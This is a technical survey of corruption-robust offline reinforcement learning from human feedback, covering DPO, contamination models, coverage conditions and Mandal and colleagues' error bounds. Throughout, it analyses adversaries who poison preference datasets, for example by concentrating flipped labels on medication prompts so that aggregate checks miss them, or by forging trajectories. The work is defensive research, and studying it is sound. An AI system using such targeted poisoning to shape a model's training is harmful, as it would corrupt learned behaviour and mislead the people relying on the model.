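# Corruption-robust guarantees for offline reinforcement learning from human feedback

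## Learning from preference data that an adversary has altered

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour instead of on a numerical score. For example, a person marks the better of two chatbot answers or two robot runs. The learner infers what people value from many such comparisons, then looks for behaviour that has more of it. In offline RLHF, the comparisons are collected beforehand, and the learner cannot try out new behaviour or ask for more comparisons. This is convenient when trials are expensive or dangerous. However, anyone who can edit the dataset can influence the resulting behaviour, and the learner cannot gather new experience to check the edits.

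*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on the reward that a learned policy loses when an attacker has altered up to a fraction ε of the records. In a particular mathematical setting, the bounds hold for any changes the attacker makes within that limit. The attacker may reverse recorded preferences or rewrite the behaviour that people compared, and careless labelling can do similar damage.

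### The setting

The learner faces a Markov decision process with horizon H. At each of the H steps, an agent in state s takes an action a, earns a reward and moves to a random new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A trajectory τ records one run, and its reward r(τ) is the sum of the rewards over the steps. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V(π) is its expected total reward. Theorists often simplify dialogue to the case H = 1, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

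The dataset consists of N records (τ⁰, τ¹, o). Two behaviour policies generated the trajectories τ⁰ and τ¹, and the label o is +1 if the person preferred τ¹ and −1 otherwise. No record contains a reward. The link between labels and rewards is an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(o = +1 | τ⁰, τ¹) = σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two trajectories have equal reward, the label is equally likely to favour either one. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Even clean data therefore contain many labels that favour the worse trajectory, so nobody can recognise a forged label by looking at it alone. The model also depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward changes no probability. For this reason, *Provable Offline Preference-Based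 Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average reward of a reference distribution before comparing policies.

Offline guarantees also need some structure that carries over from the states in the data to the others. Mandal and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process, the setting for which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave an efficient algorithm. Each state and action has a known list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(s, a), and both rewards and transitions are linear in it:

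r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_h and P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(s′).

The learner knows φ but not the reward weights θ_h or the measures μ_h. By convention, φ(s, a) has length at most 1, while θ_h and the total mass of μ_h have length at most √d. A finite problem fits the definition if each state–action pair gets its own coordinate, which makes d the number of pairs. The expected future reward of any policy, as a function of state and action, is also linear in φ, so a learner has only d weights to estimate at each step, however many states there are.

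The assumption also makes estimating the reward from comparisons a logistic regression problem, for which statisticians already had robust methods. Stacking the features of the H steps gives a vector φ(τ) with Hd entries and norm at most √H. The probability that the person prefers τ¹ to τ⁰ is then σ(θ·x), where x = φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰).

The measure of success is the suboptimality gap,

V(π\*) − V(π̂),

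where π̂ is the learned policy, π\* is a target policy, and both values use the true reward and the true transitions. The target need not be the best policy there is. If the data hardly show the best behaviour, no learner could match it, and a comparison with a policy that the data do represent is more informative. How well the clean data represent the relevant behaviour, their coverage, enters every bound in this field.

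### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The older route has two stages. The learner first fits a reward by maximum likelihood, choosing r to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻)) over the records, where τ⁺ is the preferred trajectory of a pair and τ⁻ the rejected one. It then plans, that is, it searches for a policy with high fitted reward. For language models the planning stage usually carries a penalty for straying from a reference policy π₀, the model before preference training:

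maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is now a prompt, y an answer, KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions lie apart) and β the strength of the penalty. In the offline theory Zhan and colleagues guard against errors in the fitted reward by other means. They keep every reward function whose likelihood comes close to the best and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This is pessimism, and Mandal and colleagues build on it.

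Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the first stage can be skipped. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised problem above has an explicit solution,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) is hopelessly expensive. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

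r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference of two rewards, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone, for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ) ].

Minimising L trains the policy directly on the labels, and the quantity β log(π/π₀) plays the part of an implicit reward.

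On the two-stage route, a corrupted record can distort the reward fit, and also the planning if the planner learns the transitions from the same trajectories, but the designer can protect each stage separately. DPO treats an answer as a single action and has no transitions to learn, but an error in a label directly affects the policy. The logarithmic loss makes both routes vulnerable. In the DPO gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each record has the weight σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)), where r̂ is the implicit reward, so the records that most strongly contradict the current r̂ count most. If r̂ is already 3 higher for one answer than for the other, a genuine label that agrees with this ranking has weight 0.05, while a forged label that reverses it has weight 0.95, about twenty times as much. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the logarithmic loss of a single record has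 no upper limit, while a squared loss on probabilities never exceeds 1. The robust variants of DPO change the loss.

### Three kinds of bad data

The damage a given share of bad records can do depends on who chose them and what that person knew. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines the most demanding case, strong contamination. An adversary inspects n clean samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The learner receives the resulting dataset without being told which points were replaced.

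Huber contamination is milder than strong contamination. Each record comes with probability 1 − ε from the true distribution and with probability ε from another distribution, which the adversary fixes without seeing the sample. The adversary can add bad records but cannot choose which good ones to remove. It also cannot control the number of bad records, since εN is only the expected count, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.05, the average is 50 bad records, with a standard deviation of about 7. According to *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017), a strong adversary with a budget only slightly above ε can imitate any large Huber sample. A guarantee against strong contamination therefore carries over to Huber contamination with almost no loss, but the reverse does not hold.

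In the third case there is no adversary. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped independently with probability ρ < 1/2, and that the prompts and answers are unchanged. If a share p of clean labels favours an answer, the share among noisy labels is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, so a learner who knows ρ can solve for p. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ρ is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

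To see the difference, suppose that 1,000 pairs are spread evenly over 20 kinds of prompt, 50 per kind, and that people choose the better answer 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.39. The learner estimates the lead separately for each kind, without allowing for corruption. Then 5% of the data are corrupted. The rows for random flips and Huber contamination give averages.

| What happened to the data | Labels for the better answer, worst-hit kind | Lead that the learner infers |
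|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 50 (80%) | +1.39 |
| Random flips, ρ = 0.05 | 38.5 of 50 (77%) | +1.21 |
| Huber contamination, labels only | 38 of 50 (76%) | +1.15 |
| Huber contamination, whole records | 38 of 97.5 (39%) | −0.45 |
| Strong contamination | 0 of 50 (0%) | as negative as the model allows |

Fifty flips scattered at random come to two or three for each kind of prompt, so the inferred leads shrink a little and every ranking survives. An adversary who has read the dataset can instead target one kind of prompt, say questions about medication, and reverse the 40 labels that favoured the better answer. All 50 labels for that kind then favour the worse answer, and ten alterations are left over. The other kinds can stay almost entirely clean, so a check of overall label quality would find at least 95% of the records unaltered. A larger dataset does not help if ε stays the same. With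 100,000 pairs, the targeted kind has 5,000 of them, and the adversary can alter 5,000 labels.

The two Huber rows differ because one lets the adversary corrupt only labels, while the other lets it corrupt whole records. In Zhou and colleagues' model, each label independently comes from a bad distribution with probability ε. Every label then has the same 5% chance of being corrupted, so the adversary cannot concentrate its changes on one group of comparisons. If the bad distribution covers whole records, the adversary can fill it with invented comparisons about medication, and about 50 of these are enough to outweigh the genuine ones.

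Authors do not use the names of these contamination models uniformly. Mandal and colleagues call their model "Huber contamination", but they formally assume strong contamination, in which an attacker inspects the finished dataset and arbitrarily modifies up to εN of its records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had also linked Huber's name to an adversary who inspects and replaces data, in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) adopt the same attacker, credit both earlier papers, and call the model strong contamination. Zhou and colleagues use "Huber" in the original sense and for labels only, so their guarantee and that of Mandal and colleagues concern very unequal attackers despite the shared name.

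### Forged labels and forged trajectories

An adversary who can only reverse labels is fairly limited. In the logistic model, reversing the label of a record with difference vector x has the same effect as keeping the label and replacing x with −x, so the altered record stays on a line that the data already contained. For example, if the two trajectories in every pair are equally polite, flipping labels cannot teach the learner anything, true or false, about the value of politeness.

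An attacker who can rewrite trajectories escapes this limit. It can insert a difference vector of length up to 2√H in any direction, and it will choose directions in which clean data are scarce, because a few forged records outweigh the genuine ones there. The forgeries also distort the learner's estimate of where its data are scarce, since the learner computes that estimate, the average outer product of the vectors x, from the same records. Forged trajectories can also cause planning errors. One may show an action leading to a desirable state that the action never reaches, and even a learner with a perfectly accurate reward will then plan around a false transition.

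Mandal and colleagues treat altered labels and altered features differently. They estimate the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the model to the (1 − ε) share of records that it explains best. The usual way to compute this estimate, alternating between choosing the records and refitting the model, suffices only if the attacker altered just the labels. To handle altered features, they first rescale the data with a robust covariance estimate and filter out suspicious points.

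Theorists first studied corrupted data and preference data separately. Zhang and colleagues studied offline learning from corrupted scalar rewards, where each record contains the reward for a single step and an adversary may replace a share ε of the records. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extended this work beyond linear models. Zhan and colleagues proved guarantees for offline preference data, but assumed that every label was drawn from the preference model. Neither approach covers corrupted preferences. The scalar-reward methods regress on observed rewards, which preference data lack, and Nika and colleagues note that the corruption measure used for general function approximation is not well defined without those rewards. The clean-preference methods have no defence against fabricated records. Mandal and colleagues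 combine the two approaches by estimating the reward robustly, forming a set of plausible rewards around the estimate, and planning pessimistically over that set, with an existing or new method for corrupted scalar-reward data as a subroutine.

### Reading a bound of the form g(ε) + c/√N

Most of the resulting guarantees, as Mandal and colleagues remark, take the form

suboptimality gap ≤ g(ε) + c/√N.

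The second term is ordinary sampling error. The constant c absorbs the horizon, the number of features and the quality of coverage, and quadrupling the data halves the term. The first term is the error caused by the adversary. It does not contain N, so more data does not reduce it.

The 20 kinds of prompt show why such a term is needed. Suppose the learner has unlimited data on one of them and sees 76% of labels favouring an answer, with label-only Huber contamination at ε = 0.05. The true share could be 80%, if every bad label went against the answer, or 74.7%, if every bad label went in its favour. More labels from the same source cannot distinguish these possibilities. Under random flips at a known rate of 0.05, the ambiguity disappears, since an observed 77% can only come from a true 80%. Diakonikolas and Kane show more generally that under strong contamination no estimator's error goes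 to zero as the sample grows, and that for the mean of a Gaussian distribution the error is at least of order ε even against Huber's weaker adversary.

As an invented example, let g(ε) = 2ε, c = 10 and ε = 0.05. At 1,000 records the bound is 0.10 + 0.32, and most of it is sampling error. At 100,000 records it is 0.10 + 0.03, and at ten million it is 0.10 + 0.003. The two terms are equal at 10,000 records. Well beyond that point, collecting more comparisons barely reduces the bound, while screening the existing ones still lowers ε. This is also why the theorems of Mandal and colleagues require N to be at least of the order of 1/ε². That is enough data to make the sampling term the smaller of the two, and they then leave it out of the statement.

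How fast g grows with ε matters as much as whether g is present. Mandal and colleagues obtain a g that is nearly proportional to ε under the strongest coverage condition, and others that grow like √ε or ε^(1/4) under weaker ones. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.32. Halving the last value would require cutting the corrupted share to a sixteenth of its size. A large g in an upper bound may result from the method or its analysis. Only a lower bound, which holds for every method, can establish that the corruption itself causes the error.

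When labels are flipped at random, the bound has no first term. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of √(d/N)/(1 − 2ρ) if coverage is good and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its features. A flip rate of ρ = 0.05 raises this bound by 11%, and ρ = 0.4 multiplies it by five, but in both cases it still shrinks to zero as N grows.

Collecting feedback during training does not by itself remove the floor. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an online learner that receives one comparison in each of K episodes. An adversary reverses at most C of these comparisons. With everything else fixed, the paper's bound on the total loss grows like √K + C, so the bound on the loss per episode is of order 1/√K + C/K. If the adversary can reverse a fixed fraction ε of the comparisons, so that C = εK, the second term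 is again a constant multiple of ε.

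## What the dataset must cover

An offline learner cannot find out about behaviour missing from its data. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this with three actions. Every record in the dataset shows action 1, which earns 0. In one world action 2 earns 1 and action 3 earns 0, and in another these rewards are swapped. Both worlds produce the same dataset, however many records it contains, so the learner must choose the same way in both and loses at least 1/2 in one of them.

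When the data are clean, thin coverage is less serious than missing coverage. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study comparisons of single actions with linear rewards. They measure coverage with a number Λ, which grows as the data cover the target policy more thinly. Their pessimistic method has a suboptimality gap of order Λ√(d/N), and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If Λ doubles, four times as many comparisons make up for it. If an adversary corrupts the data, adding comparisons may no longer make up for thin coverage.

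### A feature that the adversary can rewrite

Suppose a delivery robot's runs have two features, speed and noise, and the dataset has 1,000 pairs of runs. In 950 pairs, the two runs differ only by one unit of speed, and in the other 50, only by one unit of noise. The reward weight on noise is either +1 or −1, since customers may like or dislike hearing the robot coming. Clean labels would be enough to determine which, because on average 37 of the 50 would favour the noisier run if the weight is +1, and 13 if it is −1.

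Now let ε = 0.05. The adversary replaces the labels of the 50 pairs with labels drawn as if the weight had the opposite sign. The corrupted dataset then has the same distribution as a clean dataset would if the weight had that sign, so no method can recover the sign, and a larger dataset with the same proportions does not help.

The adversary can hide the sign without rewriting all 50, because about 12 alterations are enough to make the labels split evenly in both cases. With its full budget it could do this to about 216 pairs, more than four times the number it can alter. Small weights are easier to hide. If a share p of the pairs bears on noise, the adversary can use an even split to conceal any weight up to roughly 4ε/p in either direction. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.08 when half of the pairs bear on noise and 0.4 when a tenth do, however large N is. Coverage therefore has to be large relative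 to ε, and a large number of relevant records is not enough.

Uniform coverage is the condition that no direction is as exposed as noise is here. With x again the feature difference of a clean pair, let

Σ_diff = E[x xᵀ]

be the difference covariance. Uniform coverage at level ξ means that

wᵀ Σ_diff w ≥ ξ‖w‖² for every vector w.

Mandal and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a bound on the length of the features, which can be omitted if all vectors x have length at most 1. In the robot example, Σ_diff = diag(0.95, 0.05), so ξ = 0.05.

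Their first theorem requires ξ ≥ 5ε, and the factor of 5 comes from the proof. The adversary alters up to εN records, and trimmed maximum likelihood then discards another εN, all of which may be clean. The fit can thus lose 2εN clean records. Each contributed at most 1/N to the coverage of any direction, so at least ξ − 2ε remains. The curvature of the logistic likelihood determines how precisely the data fix the reward weights. Up to a constant factor, it is at least a quarter of the remaining coverage, or ξ/4 − ε/2. Subtracting another ε/2 for sampling error leaves ξ/4 − ε, which is positive only if ξ > 4ε, so requiring ξ ≥ 5ε provides a margin.

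The condition ξ ≥ 5ε also limits ε. The average squared length of x is at most 1, and the coverage levels along k perpendicular directions add up to this average, so the weakest direction has coverage of at most 1/k. Therefore ε can be at most 1/(5k). The stacked trajectory features have k = Hd entries, so with ten steps and twenty features per step, the theorem applies only if at most one record in a thousand is altered.

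The learner cannot check ξ directly, because forged pairs can make a direction appear to have coverage of up to ε even if the clean data do not cover it at all.

### Rewards and transitions need different coverage

A preference label depends only on the difference between two runs. A recorded transition, from a state and an action to the next state, is informative even if the other run of the pair contains the same one. Learning transitions therefore calls for a second covariance matrix. Nika and colleagues use one for each step,

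Σ_h = E[φ(s_h, a_h) φ(s_h, a_h)ᵀ],

and point out that with scalar rewards this matrix alone would be enough. Mandal and colleagues build theirs from the sum of the two trajectories' features,

Σ_avg = E[(φ(τ⁰) + φ(τ¹))(φ(τ⁰) + φ(τ¹))ᵀ].

A dataset can cover transitions well without containing enough information about rewards. Suppose a task has two steps and two actions, A and B, and every recorded run takes each action once, in random order. At each step half of the runs take A and half take B, so Σ_h = diag(1/2, 1/2), which is as even as possible. But people only compare "A then B" with "B then A", or two identical runs. From their labels, a learner can tell whether A is worth more early or late, but not whether "A then A" is better than "B then B". If A is worth 1/2 more than B at both steps, or 1/2 less at both steps, every label is a coin toss, so any learner will be unable to tell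 the two cases apart and will lose at least 1/2 in one of them.

Zhan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They take the probability that the target policy reaches a state and takes an action at a given step, divide it by the same probability in the data, and call the largest such ratio C_st. In the example, C_st is 2. For any C > 1 and any horizon H ≥ 2, there are problems with C_st ≤ C in which every method has a gap of order min(C − 1, 1), regardless of N. This holds even when the reward is a sum over steps. A bound on the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories, C_tr, is enough to learn the reward, but C_tr can be as large as C^H, which is 1,024 when C = 2 and H = 10.

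Comparisons of single actions avoid the trajectory ratio. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for them under per-step coverage. However, they must assume that annotators judge an action by the total reward obtainable after it under optimal play, which is difficult to do.

The opposite failure, good coverage for rewards but none for transitions, cannot happen if the planner uses both runs of each pair. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², any direction in which paired runs differ strongly must also be well covered by the runs themselves. However, if the two runs of every pair have exactly opposite features, their sums are zero and so is Σ_avg, even though the individual runs cover those features. The condition on Σ_avg is therefore stricter than learning transitions requires.

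Some directions never appear in the feature differences between actions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them cannot reveal the weight of the first feature, but this is harmless because that weight contributes equally to both rewards. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector before measuring coverage. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first action becomes (0, 1), which the data cover fully.

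In every linear Markov decision process, Σ_diff has zero coverage in at least one direction. The probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so φ(s, a)·μ_h(S) = 1 for every state and action, where μ_h(S) is the total mass of μ_h over the state space S. Subtracting one trajectory's features from another's cancels this constant, which leaves Σ_diff with zero coverage along μ_h(S). Taken literally, the uniform coverage of Σ_diff that Mandal and colleagues and Nika and colleagues assume therefore cannot hold in their own setting. But a reward weight along μ_h(S) adds the same amount to every trajectory and cannot change which policy is best, so one can impose the condition on the remaining directions only. Zhu and colleagues similarly require the reward weights to sum to zero.

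### Covering only the target policy

Uniform coverage requires data even in directions that no sensible policy would use. A pessimistic learner can do without it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the data cover the best action. The policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons N, while the loss of the pessimistic policy falls like 1/√N. The policies differ because an action with few comparisons can look best by luck. Pessimism lowers its estimates for such actions, so the quality of the data on them no longer matters.

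The relative condition number compares the target policy with the data direction by direction:

α = sup_w (wᵀ Σ_target w) / (wᵀ Σ_data w).

For rewards, both matrices are difference covariances. Mandal and colleagues allow Σ_target to come from pairs of runs, one produced by the target policy and the other by the second behaviour policy. The dataset need not cover directions in which the target policy does not vary.

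The generalized coverage ratio looks only at the target policy's mean feature vector m = E_target[φ]:

mᵀ Σ_data⁻² m ≤ ν.

*Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues, 2023) introduced this condition for clean data with scalar rewards. Mandal and colleagues give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret, which requires a vector y with m = Σ_data y and ‖y‖² ≤ ν. Since Σ_data y is the average of (y·φ)φ over the data, the target's mean features are a weighted sum of recorded features. If features have length at most 1, no record's weight y·φ exceeds √ν in size, which is useful when some records are forged. To extend the condition to a Σ_data with no inverse, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a pseudo-inverse and requires m to lie in the column space of Σ_data.

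When features have length at most 1, uniform coverage at level ξ implies α ≤ 1/ξ and ν ≤ 1/ξ². But a bound on either α or ν does not imply a bound on the other. Let Σ_data = diag(1, λ) with λ = 0.01, so the data cover the second feature thinly, and consider two target policies whose first feature is always zero.

| Second feature under the target policy | α | ν | Same ratio with Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ⁻² |
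|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 1/λ = 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always √λ = 0.1 | 1 | 1/λ = 100 | 1 |

The expected reward of the first policy does not depend on the weight of the second feature, because the positive and negative values cancel. The mean vector reflects this and α, which averages squares, does not. The second policy uses the thin feature no more than the data do, so α is 1, but squaring the inverse penalises the thin direction twice. (In a linear Markov decision process m cannot be exactly zero, because m·μ_h(S) = 1. A constant third feature takes care of this. It adds 1 to ν and raises α in the second row to 2, and the contrast survives.)

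The last column shows a milder version of the ratio, which Gabbianelli and colleagues also analyse. It never exceeds α, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. They use it when the learner knows the covariance of the behaviour policy's features, and use the version with Σ⁻² otherwise.

The second policy also shows how partial coverage can increase the error under attack. Suppose λ = ε and the thin coverage comes from an ε share of records whose second feature is ±1. As with noise in the robot example, the adversary can rewrite all the data about this feature. A change of 1 in the feature's weight changes the policy's value by √λ = √ε. So even with α = 1, an error of order √ε can remain, which is far larger than ε when ε is small.

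*Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (Neu and Okolo, 2024) shows that, with clean data and scalar rewards, it can be enough to cover a single direction in feature space instead of a whole subspace. Learning from preferences requires more coverage. Mandal and colleagues assume uniform coverage of both Σ_diff and Σ_avg for their first guarantee and a bounded α on both for their second. Their third assumes a bounded ν on Σ_avg but keeps the bounded α on Σ_diff, so it does not relax the reward-side assumption. Their overview lists this third guarantee under ν alone.

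### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Work on DPO often avoids features and compares probabilities directly. If μ(y | x) is the probability that the data contain answer y to prompt x, single-policy concentrability requires

π\*(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C for all x and y,

where π\* is the target policy. All-policy concentrability requires the same of every policy that the learner might choose, and this is a much stronger condition. Suppose that a prompt has M possible answers and that, for each answer, the candidates include a policy that always gives it. Then every answer must have probability at least 1/C in the data, so C is at least M, which is astronomical for text.

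A penalty for straying from the reference policy π₀ narrows the set of candidate policies. If the data come from π₀ and rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal penalised policy π satisfies π/π₀ ≤ e^(R/β), because the normalising sum Z(x) is at least 1. For R = 1, the bound is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Single-policy concentrability implies the linear condition on α. The average of any squared quantity under the target policy is at most C times its average under the data distribution, so α ≤ C. The same argument gives α ≤ C_tr for trajectory pairs. The converse fails whenever features generalise across answers. For example, if two answers have identical features, the data contain only one of them, and the target policy gives only the other, then C is infinite but α is 1. If every answer has its own feature coordinate, α equals the largest probability ratio and ν equals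 the sum of the squared ratios. Positive and negative features can then no longer cancel, so α ≤ √ν always holds.

Zhan and colleagues use a coefficient that adapts to whatever class of reward functions the learner considers. For a candidate reward r, let Δ_r be its error on the reward difference between two trajectories. Their coefficient is

C_r = max{0, sup_r E_target[Δ_r] / √E_data[Δ_r²]},

where the pairs in the numerator consist of one trajectory from the target policy and one from a reference distribution. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) states the same definition for prompts and answers. When the second behaviour policy serves as the reference, C_r is at most √C_tr, and for linear rewards it is also at most √α. If the target policy coincides with the reference, C_r is zero. With clean labels and known transitions, the learned policy is then, with high probability, at least as good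 as the behaviour policy that served as the reference. When the transitions are unknown, Zhan and colleagues add a separate coefficient for them, which compares errors in the predicted next state under the target policy with those under an equal mixture of the two behaviour policies.

Even when C is finite, an adversary can corrupt the data on answers the target policy is likely to give. Answers that make up a share ε of the data can have a total probability of up to Cε under the target policy. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, an adversary who can alter 1% of the records may be able to alter every record of answers that together make up 10% of the target policy's output.

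## Planning from corrupted trajectories, and the loss no method avoids

False transitions can mislead a learner even when it knows the true reward. Suppose each run starts with a choice between two doors. An agent that reaches the good room earns 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise it earns nothing. Door A leads to the good room half of the time and door B a fifth of the time. Of 1,000 recorded runs, 100 take door B, and about 20 of these reach the good room. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can rewrite 50 of the other 80 to show the agent reaching it too. The learner then sees about 70 successes in 100, chooses door B, and loses 0.3 on average at each remaining step, or 0.3(H − 1) in total. The loss grows with H because a false transition distorts the value of every later step, while a false reward distorts only the value of the step where it occurs.

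The planner must therefore also be robust to corruption. Mandal and colleagues use robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI) as the planner, a method Zhang and colleagues developed for data with scalar rewards.

### Robust least-squares value iteration

Value iteration works backwards from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is that of its best action. In a linear Markov decision process, the expected value of an action is linear in the features, whatever function V gives the values of the next states:

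E[r + V(s′) | s, a] = φ(s, a)·w.

A learner can therefore estimate w by regressing the observed sums r + V(s′) on the features. R-LSVI does this with a robust regression method:

1. Split the records at random into H batches, one for each step, and set V̂_{H+1} = 0.
2. Starting with h = H, compute y = r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) for every record in batch h.
3. Regress y on φ(s, a) robustly to obtain the weights ŵ_h.
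4. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·ŵ_h − Γ_h(s, a), cut off below 0 and above H − h + 1. The bonus Γ_h ≥ 0 is a deduction for uncertainty.
5. Let the policy choose the action with the highest Q̂_h, take this highest value as V̂_h(s), and go on to step h − 1.

Preference records contain no reward r, so Mandal and colleagues use the fitted reward φ(s, a)·θ̂_h instead. A false reward and a false next state both enter the regression only through y, so the same robust regression protects against both. The cut-off in step 4 also ensures that a single false next state can move y by at most H.

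The random split makes V̂_{h+1} independent of the batch to which the learner applies it. Each regression then has only N/H records, but the proof avoids a factor of √d in the sampling error. Zhang and colleagues consider the split unnecessary in practice.

They do not prescribe a regression method. They assume one whose error obeys bounds that are common in robust statistics. With uniform coverage of the features φ(s, a) at level ξ, and apart from sampling error, the assumed bound on the weights is of order Hε/ξ. The factor H is there because y includes the random value of the rest of the run. Errors accumulate over the steps, and the suboptimality gap is at most 2H times the largest error in any Q̂_h. Their theorem, which needs no bonus, gives a gap of order

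H³ε/ξ + H^(5/2)·poly(d)/(ξ√N),

where poly(d) is a polynomial in d. Multiplying the two factors above gives only H²ε/ξ. The third factor of H appears if all εN altered records land in the same batch of N/H, where they make up a share Hε. A random split makes this very unlikely when the batches are large, so H³ is probably too cautious.

If coverage is partial, the regression bound limits only the average squared error over the data, and the learner needs pessimism about actions that the data rarely show. The bonus provides it. Up to constants, logarithms and sampling terms, it is

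Γ_h(s, a) = H√(dε)·√(φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ), with Λ_h = Σ̂_h + εI,

where φ is short for φ(s, a), and Σ̂_h is the average of φφᵀ over batch h. The second square root is large when few records resemble (s, a). The term εI makes up for genuine records that the adversary may have removed. Because this term and the forged records both overstate the true coverage, the bonus needs the additional factor √d. Even for an action that the data do not cover at all, the bonus stays of order H√d, since Λ_h is at least εI.

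With this bonus, the estimates are too low rather than too high, and the gap is at most twice the sum of the bonuses that the target policy meets on average. If the relative condition number is α, the average of √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) under the target policy is of order √(dα). Over H steps the gap is then of order

H · H√(dε) · √(dα) = H²d√(αε).

The error now grows as √ε instead of ε. Zhang and colleagues compared their bonus with an older one from online learning, Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), in a simulation with three features, a million records and ε = 0.01. With good coverage, the older bonus was only slightly above the largest error an adversary could cause, and their bonus was looser. As the coverage of one feature approached zero, the older bonus grew rapidly while theirs remained bounded. They suggest that a tighter bonus might restore a rate proportional to ε. For linear features in general, a bound on α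 alone does not guarantee that rate. In the earlier example of a thinly covered feature, α is at most 2, but an adversary can still cause an error of order √ε for any method.

### The first guarantee for preference data

Mandal and colleagues divide the preference records into three parts. They estimate the difference covariance from one part, fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood on another, and give the remaining part to the planner together with the fitted reward. The planner can be any robust RL oracle. Let f(ε) be the most by which its policy falls short of the best one for the reward it receives. The theorem requires uniform coverage of Σ_diff with ξ ≥ 5ε, and N at least of order H^(3/2)(d + log(1/δ))/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

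V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ f(ε) + 2√(Hd)·C·(ε/ξ)·exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where C is a constant and L bounds the length of the trajectory features.

The proof separates the error in planning from the error in the reward. Write V\*(θ) for the best achievable value under reward weights θ, V(π̂; θ) for the value of the learned policy under the same weights, and θ\* for the true weights. Then the gap equals

[V\*(θ\*) − V\*(θ̂)] + [V\*(θ̂) − V(π̂; θ̂)] + [V(π̂; θ̂) − V(π̂; θ\*)].

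The middle bracket is the planning error, which is at most f(ε). It involves only the fitted reward, so planning does not require the true one. The outer brackets are the errors that the fitted reward introduces in the best value and in the learned policy's value. At each step, a policy's average feature vector has length at most 1, so the last bracket is at most the sum of the lengths ‖θ̂_h − θ\*_h‖, which is at most √H‖θ̂ − θ\*‖. Mandal and colleagues use the larger factor √(Hd) for the first bracket, but the √H argument also works there with π\* in place of π̂, so the √d in the theorem could be removed. Their analysis of trimmed maximum likelihood gives a distance ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ of order ε^(1−o(1))/ξ if L is fixed.

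If Σ_avg also has uniform coverage, R-LSVI can serve as the planner, and f(ε) is of order H³ε/ξ once N is at least of order poly(d)/ε². A single call to it gives a gap of order

(H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε^(1−o(1)).

Ignoring δ, the term ε^(1 − o(1)) is ε·exp(√log(1/ε)). It equals about 0.086 at ε = 0.01 and 0.0021 at ε = 0.0001, so dividing the corruption by 100 divides this term by about 41.

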